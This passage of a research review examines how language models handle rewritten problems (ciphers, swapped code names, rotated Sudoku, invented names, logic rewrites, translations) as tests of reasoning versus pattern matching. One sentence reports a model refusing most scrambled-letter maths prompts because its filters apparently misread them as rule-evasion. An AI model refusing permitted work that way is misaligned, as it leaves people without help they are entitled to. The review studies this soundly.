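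*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version with five models, found that accuracy peaked at a shift of 13 for all but one of them. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had a more general method. The probability of the input usually mattered much less than that of the output. The main exception was a task asking for the birthdays of public figures, where the answer has to come from outside the prompt.

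These models had to answer directly, whereas OpenAI's o1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, but it came back on harder versions of the tasks. For example, o1 was better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with "i". On acronyms it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, an asymmetry that a test of accuracy alone would miss.

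*CipherBank* (2025) found that models often decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from its meaning, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable messages, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59.2 to 25.1.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, but the two sets differ in more than familiarity. Disguising the usual wording of the problems was a more informative test, and it lowered performance by over 20%.

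### A corpus or a capacity

These results could mean that the models learned patterns in their training text rather than a general ability. A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 presumably knows a rule that also works for 2. GPT-4's score of 2% suggests that it either lacked such a rule or couldn't apply it when it had to answer directly.

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, also argues that language models model their corpus, but for a different reason. In his view, human language relies on structures richer than an ordered list, such as graphs, while a simple transformer supports lists at most. He does not think this makes the models trivial. On his account, language is itself a technology for producing new language from context, and people and models have learned to use it by different means. His argument concerns the simplest transformers and does not depend on evidence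 about word frequency.

The same effects could also come from a rational learner with unequal evidence, which relies on what is common when it cannot extract enough information from the passage. Even the frequency strategy for countries makes some sense, because Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how often text mentions a country and how large it is (both on logarithmic scales). A learner that knows nothing else about two countries can therefore guess which is larger with better than chance accuracy by picking the one mentioned more often.

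This defence works better for rare answers than for rare tasks. A decoder that has learned the rule but sometimes misreads a letter should prefer "own" to "owl", as a person reading bad handwriting would. But the rarity of a shift of 2 justifies failure only in a learner that treats each shift as a separate task. Examples of the shifts 1, 3 and 13 are also evidence about the general rule, and a learner that had learned the symmetry would combine them. GPT-4's failure on the shift of 2 is therefore better evidence of an unlearned symmetry than its errors on unlikely sentences. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible.

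### People's reasoning also depends on content

People can reason even though content affects their judgments, so sensitivity to content doesn't rule out a capacity to reason. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models logic problems with the same form but different contents. People often call this argument valid: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to do so if we replace writing essays with being professors, although both arguments have the same invalid form. In a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

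People and models in the 2024 study both judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Their results were also similar on the Wason task, in which one chooses the cards that must be turned over to check a rule. For example, four cards show "D", "F", "3" and "7", and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. A rule about the drinking age, with ages and drinks on the cards, has the same logic but is easier. The larger models generally did better than the people on this task and made somewhat different errors.

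The effect also appears outside formal logic. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday situations. For example, if Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him, but people were right 64% of the time for distant places and 58% for nearby objects. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions later, so inattention is not a good explanation.

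Two leading models were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, but their pattern of errors was less humanlike than that of some weaker models. Disturbing individual units inside models also showed that units responding to specific content contributed more to the match with human answers than units responding to the structure of a problem.

The comparison with people shows that we cannot infer from content effects alone that a system cannot reason. It does not show that the effects are rational, because people and models may share the same flaw. Models may even have acquired it from the human-written text they learned from. Lampinen and colleagues consider this possibility, and also the possibility that both people and models learned to favour believable conclusions because believable things are usually true.

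The human effects may also be smaller on shift ciphers, the tasks most relevant here. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also misread "owl" as "own" but would handle different shifts more evenly than language models do. They did not test people on the ciphers.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data to find out where content effects come from. Chan and colleagues did this for country names. When all countries were about equally common in the training text, the models relied much less on frequency early in training and learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause the bias, although selecting the texts may also have changed their topics.

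It does not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that the bias will weaken when no name is more common than another. A better experiment would keep the frequencies unequal but remove their correlation with area. A rational learner would then stop using frequency to judge size, while a model that merely favours common words would continue.

One result points towards the second outcome, at least early in training. Chan and colleagues also asked the largest model which of two things was smaller, a question for which the more common name is usually the wrong answer. At the first available checkpoint, frequency was still the best predictor of the model's answers in eight of nine such tasks. The model was apparently predicting a common word regardless of the question. Doing so may be reasonable for next-token prediction, but it is not a rational way to answer.

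We could adapt the held-out-pose experiment to ciphers by removing every example of one shift from the training text. Only a model that had learned the general rule would decode the missing shift about as well as the others.

We can also vary the strength of the evidence without retraining the model. In the first row of the table above, the odds of the right answer to the two-name puzzle are 1,980 to 1 when it is "Anna" and about 0.2 to 1 when it is "Odila". The strength of the evidence is the square root of the product of these odds, 20, and the bias towards "Anna" is the square root of their ratio, 99. If we add a second, independent clue of the same strength, a rational learner should assign "Odila" a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.17 when it is the right answer. The measured strength should rise to 400 while the bias stays at 99. If the model has only learned which names usually appear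 in such sentences, extra clues about the rare name should help much less.

Letting a model reason step by step is a rougher way to strengthen the evidence. It improved GPT-4's decoding, but accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, it also helped a strong model with the abstract versions of the Wason task. Both results are consistent with a learner whose bias stays the same while its evidence improves. However, step-by-step reasoning also breaks a rare task into more common ones, so a model of the corpus could improve too.

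Experiments on logic can separate form from belief more directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a benchmark of 960 arguments, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. A model that calls every believable argument valid is right about only half of the believable ones. The score is accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE measures the effect of content, so even an accurate model scores lower if believability affects its answers.

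The two explanations may each describe part of the same model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who traced the components that language models use to judge such arguments. They found reasoning mechanisms that did not depend on content, but these were entangled with world knowledge. Such a model has learned the task's symmetry but can still give answers that break it.

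## Tests of language models where the correct answer is known to transform

Some rewrites of a problem determine exactly what happens to the correct answer. If a model solves one version and fails another, it has made a mistake, even if the second version is rare in ordinary text. Programming languages are a clear case, because their rules determine what a program does after someone swaps two names in it.

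### Swapped functions and new numbers

In Python, `len` returns the length of a list and `print` displays its argument. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. A program must then use `len(print(x))` to display the length of x, and the usual `print(len(x))` is wrong.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 tests on this idea. They took functions from public code, each with a description of what it does, and added a line that exchanged two built-in names. Then they compared the probabilities that language models assigned to two continuations: the original code, which was now wrong, and the same code with the names exchanged, which was right. Models from the GPT-3, OPT, CodeGen and FLAN-T5 families preferred the wrong code every time, and in the GPT-3 and OPT families larger models tended to prefer it more strongly.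 When chat models had to choose between the two programs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two versions of Claude were right 10–18% of the time.

Random guesses would have been right half the time, so these models were following the usual meanings of the names. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds strongly favored those meanings, because `len(print(x))` hardly ever occurs in real code, and the models had only a single line of evidence against them. Larger models may have done worse because they had learned those odds better. All of these models are now long out of date.

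Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, into templates. They filled in each template 50 times with different names and numbers, which gave 50 new sets of 100 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. One possible reason for the higher scores is that the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

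Only changing the names tests equivariance in the strict sense. Both 3 + 5 and 2 × 4 equal 8, but if we add 1 to every number, the answers become 10 and 15. No rule gives the new answer from the old one alone, so anyone writing a test with new numbers has to compute each correct answer from the template.

The scores also varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, but chance alone could produce a spread this large. If a pupil has an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of the pupil's score is 4 points, and 50 such scores typically span about 18 points. The lower average on the new questions is therefore better evidence of pattern matching than the spread is.

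In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65% and also clearly affected o1-preview. The remarks don't change the correct answer, although a reader used to school problems might suspect that every number matters.

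### Right in one version, right in every version

A comparison of average scores can miss most of what a rewrite does. Hong and colleagues therefore follow each problem through all its versions. Let a_g(x) be 1 if the model's answer to version g of problem x is right after back-mapping, which undoes the transformation on the answer, and 0 if it is wrong. For m versions, they define three measures, each averaged over the problems:

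- Accuracy is (1/m) Σ a_g(x), the share of versions the model gets right.
- "Any" is the largest a_g(x), which is 1 if the model gets at least one version right.
- "All" is the smallest a_g(x), which is 1 only if the model gets every version right.

With two versions, let b be the share of problems that the rewrite breaks (right before, wrong after) and r the share that it repairs. Then

change in accuracy = r − b, and any − all = r + b.

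Hong and colleagues renamed the variables in problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and gave both versions to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a text with hidden tokens and can fill them in any order instead of writing from left to right. Renaming changed whether the model's answer was correct on 17.9% of the problems. The model failed 8.1% of the problems after solving them in their original form, which is more than a quarter of those it had originally solved. It also solved 9.8% that it had originally failed. Because these losses and gains mostly cancelled out, accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 30.2%.

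Sudoku allows a more exact test, since rotating or reflecting a board does the same to its solution. Hong and colleagues presented each partly filled board in all eight orientations and scored only the cells whose digits can be deduced from the visible ones. The last column of the table below is the accuracy raised to the eighth power, which is how often a model would be right in all eight orientations if its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

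| Model | Scored cells | Accuracy | Any | All | All, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 16 | 49.7% | 97.7% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Dream-7B | 24 | 89.3% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 40.4% |
| Dream-7B | 32 | 68.0% | 98.9% | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| iLLaDA-8B | 32 | 75.2% | 99.0% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 32 | 66.3% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 3.7% |

If Dream-7B were exactly equivariant, it would solve 68% of the hardest boards in every orientation. It actually solves 17.4% in every orientation, which is much closer to the 4.6% expected if its attempts at each orientation were independent.

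The models were more consistent when filling in missing parts of programs. When Hong and colleagues renamed the identifiers, LLaDA-8B completed at least one of the two versions correctly in 59.4% of the pairs and both in 34.1%. When they inserted lines that do nothing, the figures were 58.3% and 24.0%. Renaming an identifier is a milder change than swapping `len` and `print`, because the new name doesn't have to contradict a familiar meaning.

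Models that write from left to right have the same weakness. Qwen2.5-7B correctly filled in four missing cells only 57.5% of the time. It solved each of the 500 boards in at least one orientation but only 1.6% of them in every orientation, close to the 1.2% expected if its attempts were independent.

Format explains only some of these failures. Of Qwen's 4,000 answers, 663 were unreadable, but another 1,036 were readable and wrong. Qwen solved every board at least once, so no board can account for more than seven of those 1,036 answers, and they must be spread over at least 1,036/7 = 148 boards. On each of those boards, Qwen gave both a right answer and a readable wrong one.

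### Controls for random decoding

Two answers from a language model may differ only because it picks tokens at random. The results above come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so any change in the answer must come from the rewrite. But greedy decoding can turn a small difference in probability into a different answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.51 in one version and 0.49 in the other, the model may get the first right and the second wrong.

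Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with random decoding and added a control. For a problem with eight versions, they ran the original version eight times and compared the results with one run of each version. If every version has the same chance of success and the runs are independent, the gap between how often the model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time should be about the same in both cases.

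| Task and model | Original repeated: all / any | One run per version: all / any | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with 32 cells, Dream-7B | 55.1% / 74.4% | 17.4% / 99.9% | 63.2 points |
| Code, Dream-7B | 40.9% / 59.3% | 29.3% / 62.7% | 15.0 points |
| Mathematics, LLaDA-8B | 16.8% / 29.4% | 16.2% / 33.7% | 5.0 points |

In all 15 comparisons of this kind, the gap was larger across versions of a question than when the question stayed the same. The increase was 21.8 to 81.5 points on Sudoku, 9.5 to 15.0 on code, and 3.1 to 6.8 on mathematics. On mathematics, the increase was within statistical error for two of the four models, and most of LLaDA-8B's gap appeared even when the question stayed the same.

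Random decoding causes another problem when researchers estimate a success rate for each version and compare the best with the worst. Suppose all eight versions have a true success rate of 50% and we run each one 16 times. By chance alone, the best version will typically score about 68% and the worst about 32%. To avoid this bias, Hong and colleagues estimate how much the success probability varies between versions by comparing separate runs. For two runs of every version, the estimate is

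V = (1/m) Σ (a_g − ā)(a′_g − ā′),

where a_g and a′_g are the results for version g in the first and second run, and ā and ā′ are the averages of each run over the versions. Chance errors in one run are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel on average. The expected value of V is the true variance between versions. With more runs, they average over all pairs of runs.

Randomness can also make a system equivariant without making it more accurate. Suppose we turn each board to a random orientation, run the model once and turn the answer back. Hong and colleagues prove that the distribution of answers then transforms exactly as it should and that the average success rate stays the same. If the model always solves a certain board in four orientations and always fails in the other four, the new system solves it half the time, whatever the board's starting orientation. The system's answer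 probabilities are equivariant, but the chance that it solves this board in all of eight independent runs is only 1 in 256.

### Training that improves consistency

Data augmentation, the obvious remedy, did little by itself when Hong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on Sudoku. Changing which cells were hidden during training helped most. Diffusion language models normally learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. In reasoning-state masking, the model instead sees the cells that a step-by-step solver would have filled in by a certain point and has to predict all the others. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with these two methods on boards with 48 scored cells.

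| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | All | All, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 47.7% | 36.6% |
| With augmentation | 87.2% | 46.0% | 33.4% |
| With reasoning states | 94.0% | 74.8% | 61.0% |
| With both | 96.6% | 86.1% | 75.8% |

The benefit of solver states depends on which cells are visible together. To rule out the number of hidden cells as the only cause, Hong and colleagues hid the same number of cells in the same puzzles but chose them at random. With augmentation, the resulting model solved 52.6% of the boards in every orientation, 33.5 points less than with solver states.

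The last column suggests that most of the rise from 47.7% to 86.1% comes from fewer mistakes, and less of it from the remaining mistakes falling on the same boards. If attempts were independent, the increase in accuracy would by itself raise the figure from about 37% to 76%. An experiment with mazes had a similar result. Solver states raised a small model's average success from 92.0% to 94.1%, but success varied slightly more between orientations than before.

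Augmentation helped more when the model trained on solver states, and Hong and colleagues offer an explanation. If a puzzle always appears in the same orientation, the part of each weight update that is specific to this orientation repeats instead of cancelling. They express the noise in the average update over n examples as

Σ/n + αC,

where Σ is the ordinary variation between examples and C measures the part specific to the orientation. The factor α is 1 − 1/n if every puzzle keeps one orientation and 0 if every example gets a new one. In a model with 50 million parameters, C was about 11 times as large for solver states as for random ones, so fresh orientations had more noise to remove.

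Changing the architecture may help too. Ordinary position encodings cannot guarantee that a model respects the symmetry of a board written as a line. In a pilot on 200 boards, replacing a very small model's encoding with one based on row and column distances raised its average success from 8.7% to 25.6%, and its estimated success in the worst orientation from 0.6% to 8.9%.

When a program can check answers, it may be simpler to let the model try several times. A 50-million-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning solved about 43% of the boards in one attempt. With eight attempts and a program that selected an answer obeying the rules, it solved about 92%. Voting on each cell across eight attempts lowered average success to 39.5%, because cells from different attempts may conflict.

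### Invented names and back-mapped answers

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses invented names to test whether a model relies on the supplied text or on facts it remembers. It also uses the test to decide whether a system should answer at all. For example, if someone asks who runs Procter & Gamble and supplies passages that only describe its products, a model may answer with a name it remembers from training that the passages don't support.

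The method has four steps:

1. A program finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and the passages.
2. It replaces each with an invented one of the same type wherever it appears, and never gives two of them the same replacement.
3. The model answers the new question, and the program back-maps any invented name in the answer to the real one.
4. The program does this with three sets of invented names. It gives the user the model's original answer if at least two of the three back-mapped answers agree with it, and otherwise withholds it.

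One question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage mentions only that he was a winger for much of his career. The model answered "winger" at first and in five repeated runs. With invented names for Bale, it answered "winger" once and twice replied that the passage did not contain the information, so the program withheld the answer. The correct answer contains no name, so back-mapping does not change it and the test is one of invariance.

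Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of changing the names in questions given to GPT-5.1. The table shows how often the model's answer, after the names were changed back, matched its answer to the original question.

| Change | Passages support the answer | Passages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names of the same type | 80.4% | 21.5% |
| Other real names of the same type | 68.7% | 47.5% |
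| Different wording for the same names | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 34.0% | 21.0% |

Changing only the wording cannot show whether a model relied on memory, because the model can still recognise the names and recall the answer. Substituting other real names introduces other facts associated with those names. Only invented names give high agreement when the passages support the answer and low agreement when they do not. About a fifth of the comparisons still failed despite sufficient evidence, so a disagreement does not prove that the model relied on memory.

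The benefit was largest when no passage supported an answer. On FaithEval, which consists of such questions, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 5.1% of the questions by itself and 70.1% with Twin Worlds. Mistral-Small's rate rose from 28.8% to 65.6%. A competing method, which checks whether the evidence is sufficient, declined 70.7% of the FaithEval questions with GPT-5.1. But it also declined 49.6% of the questions in MIRAGE, which GPT-5.1 alone answered correctly 91.3% of the time. Twin Worlds declined 0.5% of the MIRAGE questions.

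A harder test used 200 unanswerable questions on which the model kept repeating the same answer and the sufficiency check favoured answering. Twin Worlds declined to answer 71% of them, while four other methods declined 18% to 31%. Two more methods declined 9% and 11%, but the comparison is unfair to them because Nguyen and colleagues selected questions on which those two were likely to fail.

When the evidence was sufficient, GPT-5.1's accuracy was already high and rose only slightly, from 93.2% to 93.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, and from 91.3% to 93.0% on MIRAGE. The withholding rule cannot explain even these small gains, because it can only keep or withhold an answer, and it withheld just 0.3% of answers on HotpotQA and 0.5% on MIRAGE. Something else must have contributed, such as different prompts or random variation.

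An answer that passes this test follows from the passages, but the passages may be wrong. If they name the wrong chief executive, a model that follows them will repeat the mistake in every version.

### Problems with the same logical form

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models judge logically equivalent arguments alike. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. The researchers translate the problem into formal logic, apply one of 20 changes that preserve its logic, and have a language model translate the result back into English. The correct answer stays the same, so these are tests of invariance.

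One change turns "all social media applications have chat features or video features" into "all objects with property P have property Q or property R". Others reorder the premises or add a false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one", which does not affect whether the conclusion is true.

Zhou and colleagues gave six models 3,091 pairs of problems. The last three columns of the table cover all possible results for a pair, so they add up to 100% apart from rounding.

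| Model | Original right | Both right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 65.4% | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

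Both answers were wrong in 20% to 30% of the pairs with matching answers, depending on the model. DeepSeek Reasoner was the least consistent model but also the least likely to repeat a wrong answer.

Changing the premises, such as by reordering them, caused inconsistent answers in 16% of cases on average. Renaming symbols did so in 33% and changing the conclusion in 34%. One model correctly judged a conclusion about a text-summarisation program to be true, but answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful words. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models depend on familiar words rather than on logical structure. People show the same weakness on the Wason task, so it does not rule out an ability to reason.

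Some of the inconsistency could come from bad translations. The researchers had GPT-5.4 check 360 inconsistent pairs for changes of meaning. It flagged 54, and a manual check of these found four real translation errors. In one other case, the program had misread the model's answer, so about 1.4% of the 360 reports were false. This may be an underestimate, because the manual check covered only the flagged pairs. Random decoding is another possible cause for o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, which did not allow greedy decoding.

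Worked examples in the prompt made most of the models more consistent. The share of pairs with different answers fell from 26.8% to 18.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 29.4% to 20.5% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The examples may have helped the models reason, or they may have shown them what "unknown" means in the task, in which case some of the earlier inconsistency came from misunderstanding the task.

### Refusals, decoding failures and failures of reasoning

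Harder rewrites test whether a model can still read the problem. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 rewrites to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some reverse the letters of each word, some interleave two problems, and some write the text in a zigzag on a grid. The rewrites don't change the mathematics or the answer, and the researchers confirmed with a program that each one can be undone exactly. They told the model which rule they had used for all but one simple rewrite.

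GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but this was because it refused most of the prompts that rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. These refusals make the model less useful, but we can't tell from them whether it could have solved the problems.

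The open-weight models' drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret, because a model has to recover the text before it can solve the problem. If it recovers 75% of the problems and solves 90% of those, its accuracy is 67.5%, even if it is as good at mathematics as before. Results on two similar rewrites of the same problems show how much accuracy depends on recovering the text. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, which separates the letters of every word, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen solved about 1%.

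Long responses also cause failures. The benchmark marks an answer wrong if the model reaches the limit of 32,000 tokens, and on one grid rewrite Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. Decoding at length may also harm the reasoning that follows. When Golikov and colleagues gave the open-weight models several ordinary problems in a row, their accuracy on the last problem fell. To separate these causes, we could ask each model to write out the recovered problem and count its mathematical mistakes only when it has recovered the problem correctly.

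The benchmark also includes a test similar to the 2023 one with swapped Python functions. In one rewrite, the prompt contradicts the familiar meanings of some words by defining them as their opposites, so that "most" means "least". All eight models, including the open-weight models that failed on scrambled letters, handled changes of this kind relatively well. Recent models can evidently follow such redefinitions in mathematics problems, but the original test would have to be repeated to show that they can also do so in code.

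## Paraphrase and translation as tests of meaning

When we rotate a Sudoku board or swap two names, we know exactly what should happen to the answer. Few questions allow such exact changes, but a looser test requires only that the change preserve the question's meaning. If a model's answer depends on that meaning and not on the wording, the answer should mean the same thing after the question is paraphrased or translated. Paraphrases do not form a group, so there is no orbit to check, but we can still compare the answers to any two versions of a question.

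The idea has roots in Gottlob Frege's 1892 distinction between what an expression refers to and how the expression presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, and someone who knows this should state the same facts about the planet under either name. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues applied a similar test to language models with ParaRel, a set of incomplete sentences such as "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on". A model that has learned which network showed the series should complete both in the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often failed to do so.

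### Models that translate their own questions

If a model answers two versions of a question differently, it may simply not have recognised them as equivalent. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, therefore had the model write the second version itself. GPT-3.5 answered a question in English, translated it into another language, and answered its own translation in a separate request. Their measure is

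C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*),

where rᵢ and rᵢ* are the answers to the two versions of question i, and f is 1 if the answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. A model that gives the capital of Morocco as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German is consistent, although the capital is Rabat.

One task, PAWS-X, requires the model to determine whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. The other, XNLI, requires it to determine whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

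| Task and translation | All questions | English answer right | English answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, English to German | 84% | 89% | 67% |
| PAWS-X, English to Chinese | 76% | 78% | 71% |
| XNLI, English to German | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| XNLI, English to Chinese | 67% | 71% | 57% |

Random variation explains little of the disagreement between languages, because GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 98% to 99% of the time when asked the same English question twice. But some of the agreement is due to chance. On PAWS-X, the model was right on 77% of the English questions and 76% of its German translations. If its mistakes in the two languages had been independent, the answers would still have agreed 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.24 = 64% of the time. They actually agreed 84% of the time, so the answers are related, though about one in six changed with the language.

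*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) added English paraphrases, three more European languages and questions about simple facts. On questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, consistency between a question and its English paraphrase was as low as 61.5%, compared with 88.9% when the wording stayed the same. When the answers were inconsistent, the model had usually named a different athlete, often the winner of another medal in the same race.

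### Poor translation or poor understanding

A model that mistranslates a question answers a different one. To check for this, Ohmer and colleagues asked native speakers to review the translated instructions and compared the other translations with reference versions. Translation quality correlated only weakly with consistency (−0.06 to 0.21). Keeping only the best translations changed consistency by less than three percentage points, and replacing the model's translations with the reference versions lowered it in six of seven cases. Translation errors mattered more for sums written out in words, where GPT-3.5 got at least one number wrong in 19% of its Swedish translations.

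They also translated the instructions and the sentences separately. On XNLI, consistency was 57.9% with German instructions and English sentences, but 88.5% with English instructions and German sentences. Much of the inconsistency on this task therefore came from how the model interpreted a complicated instruction rather than how it understood the sentences.

Questions about writers and companies gave more direct evidence that the model's knowledge depended on language. With one exception, GPT-3.5 did relatively better when the language of the question matched the writer's or company's country. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across all the languages. It would not have this advantage if it could use each fact equally well in every language.

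### When "yes" should match "ja"

*Alignment from equivariance II*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using translation to find out what a model means by its moral answers. The author wants to express moral rules as equivariance conditions. But a small change in wording can greatly change how a model represents a sentence internally, so the rules should apply to meanings instead of sentences. For yes-or-no questions, the procedure is:

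1. Ask the model in English whether one should do X.
2. Have the model translate the question into German.
3. Ask the German question.
4. Count the model as language-equivariant on this question if "yes" goes with "ja" or "no" with "nein".

Longer answers cannot be matched word for word, so the model answers both versions freely and is then asked whether each answer is a reasonable translation of the other. It passes if it answers yes. The author compares the choice of language to the angle of a camera, which changes the picture but not the object, and hopes that questions with matching answers will show the model's meaning independently of its wording.

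A reader replied that the difficulty is defining what to compare. The reader wanted to examine the model's internal activity over a long chain of reasoning as well as its answers, but thought the relevant quantities were much less well defined than the features of an image network. This objection is weak against the yes-or-no test, which compares two words, but stronger against the version for longer answers. Two answers may recommend the same action for different reasons or with different confidence, and the phrase "reasonable translation" is not precise enough to determine whether they match.

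A model that always gives the same answer passes the yes-or-no version, as it does other tests of invariance. Adding the question of whether one should refrain from X would expose a model that approves of everything.

The proposal assumes that someone who speaks English and German holds the same moral beliefs in both languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites experiments in which bilingual people judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language. These people presumably meant what they said in both languages, so a model that fails the test may also mean something by its answers.

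Li and colleagues gave models about 1,900 dilemmas in English and Chinese. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese. For nine models, the researchers varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. On the dilemmas from an English-language forum, switching the language of the reasoning changed the share of harsh verdicts by 7.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the language of the story. The instructions for reasoning in Chinese told the model to act as a native speaker, so part of the larger effect may come from playing a role.

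The nine models' highest rates of changed verdicts ranged from 16% to 37%, so all of them would fail the language-equivariance test on many questions. Yet the relative importance of values such as care and loyalty stayed much the same across languages. The main difference was that most models were more lenient in Chinese. A model that kept the same priorities across languages but changed its threshold for blame would fail mostly on borderline cases. A single pass rate cannot distinguish such a model from one whose answers follow no stable values.

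### One model as translator and judge

In the LessWrong procedure, the model translates the question, answers it in both languages and judges whether the answers match, so the test can miss a mistake that the model repeats across these steps. Suppose a model treats the German word "Gift", which means poison, as the word for a present. It uses "Gift" to translate "Should I give my neighbour a gift?", then interprets the translation as a question about a present and answers "ja". The test counts this as a match with the English answer "yes", although a German speaker would read "ja" as recommending poison.

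Round-trip translation has the same weakness, because "Gift" would come back into English as "gift". Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, acknowledge that a good round trip does not guarantee good translations along the way. They translated 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages and back into English. A different model then compared the result with the original, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it scored at least 80.

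| Model | Chains of widely used languages | Chains with low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3% | 1.0% |

The low-resource chains include languages such as Amharic and Quechua, for which models have had little training text. Failures in these chains are easier to interpret than successes, because if a text comes back with a different meaning, some step must have changed it. These failures also limit the method of having a model translate its own questions, because if DeepSeek's answers in English and Amharic differ, bad translation is an obvious explanation.

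Using different models to write and check paraphrases reduces the problem. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on choices such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of the prompts, and separate judges rejected any version that changed the meaning or the constraints. On the remaining 262, the four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices. Faghih and colleagues had one model both write and check paraphrases, but added a separate program that tested whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, so a few of the remaining paraphrases may have changed the question.

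### Agreement without a shared meaning

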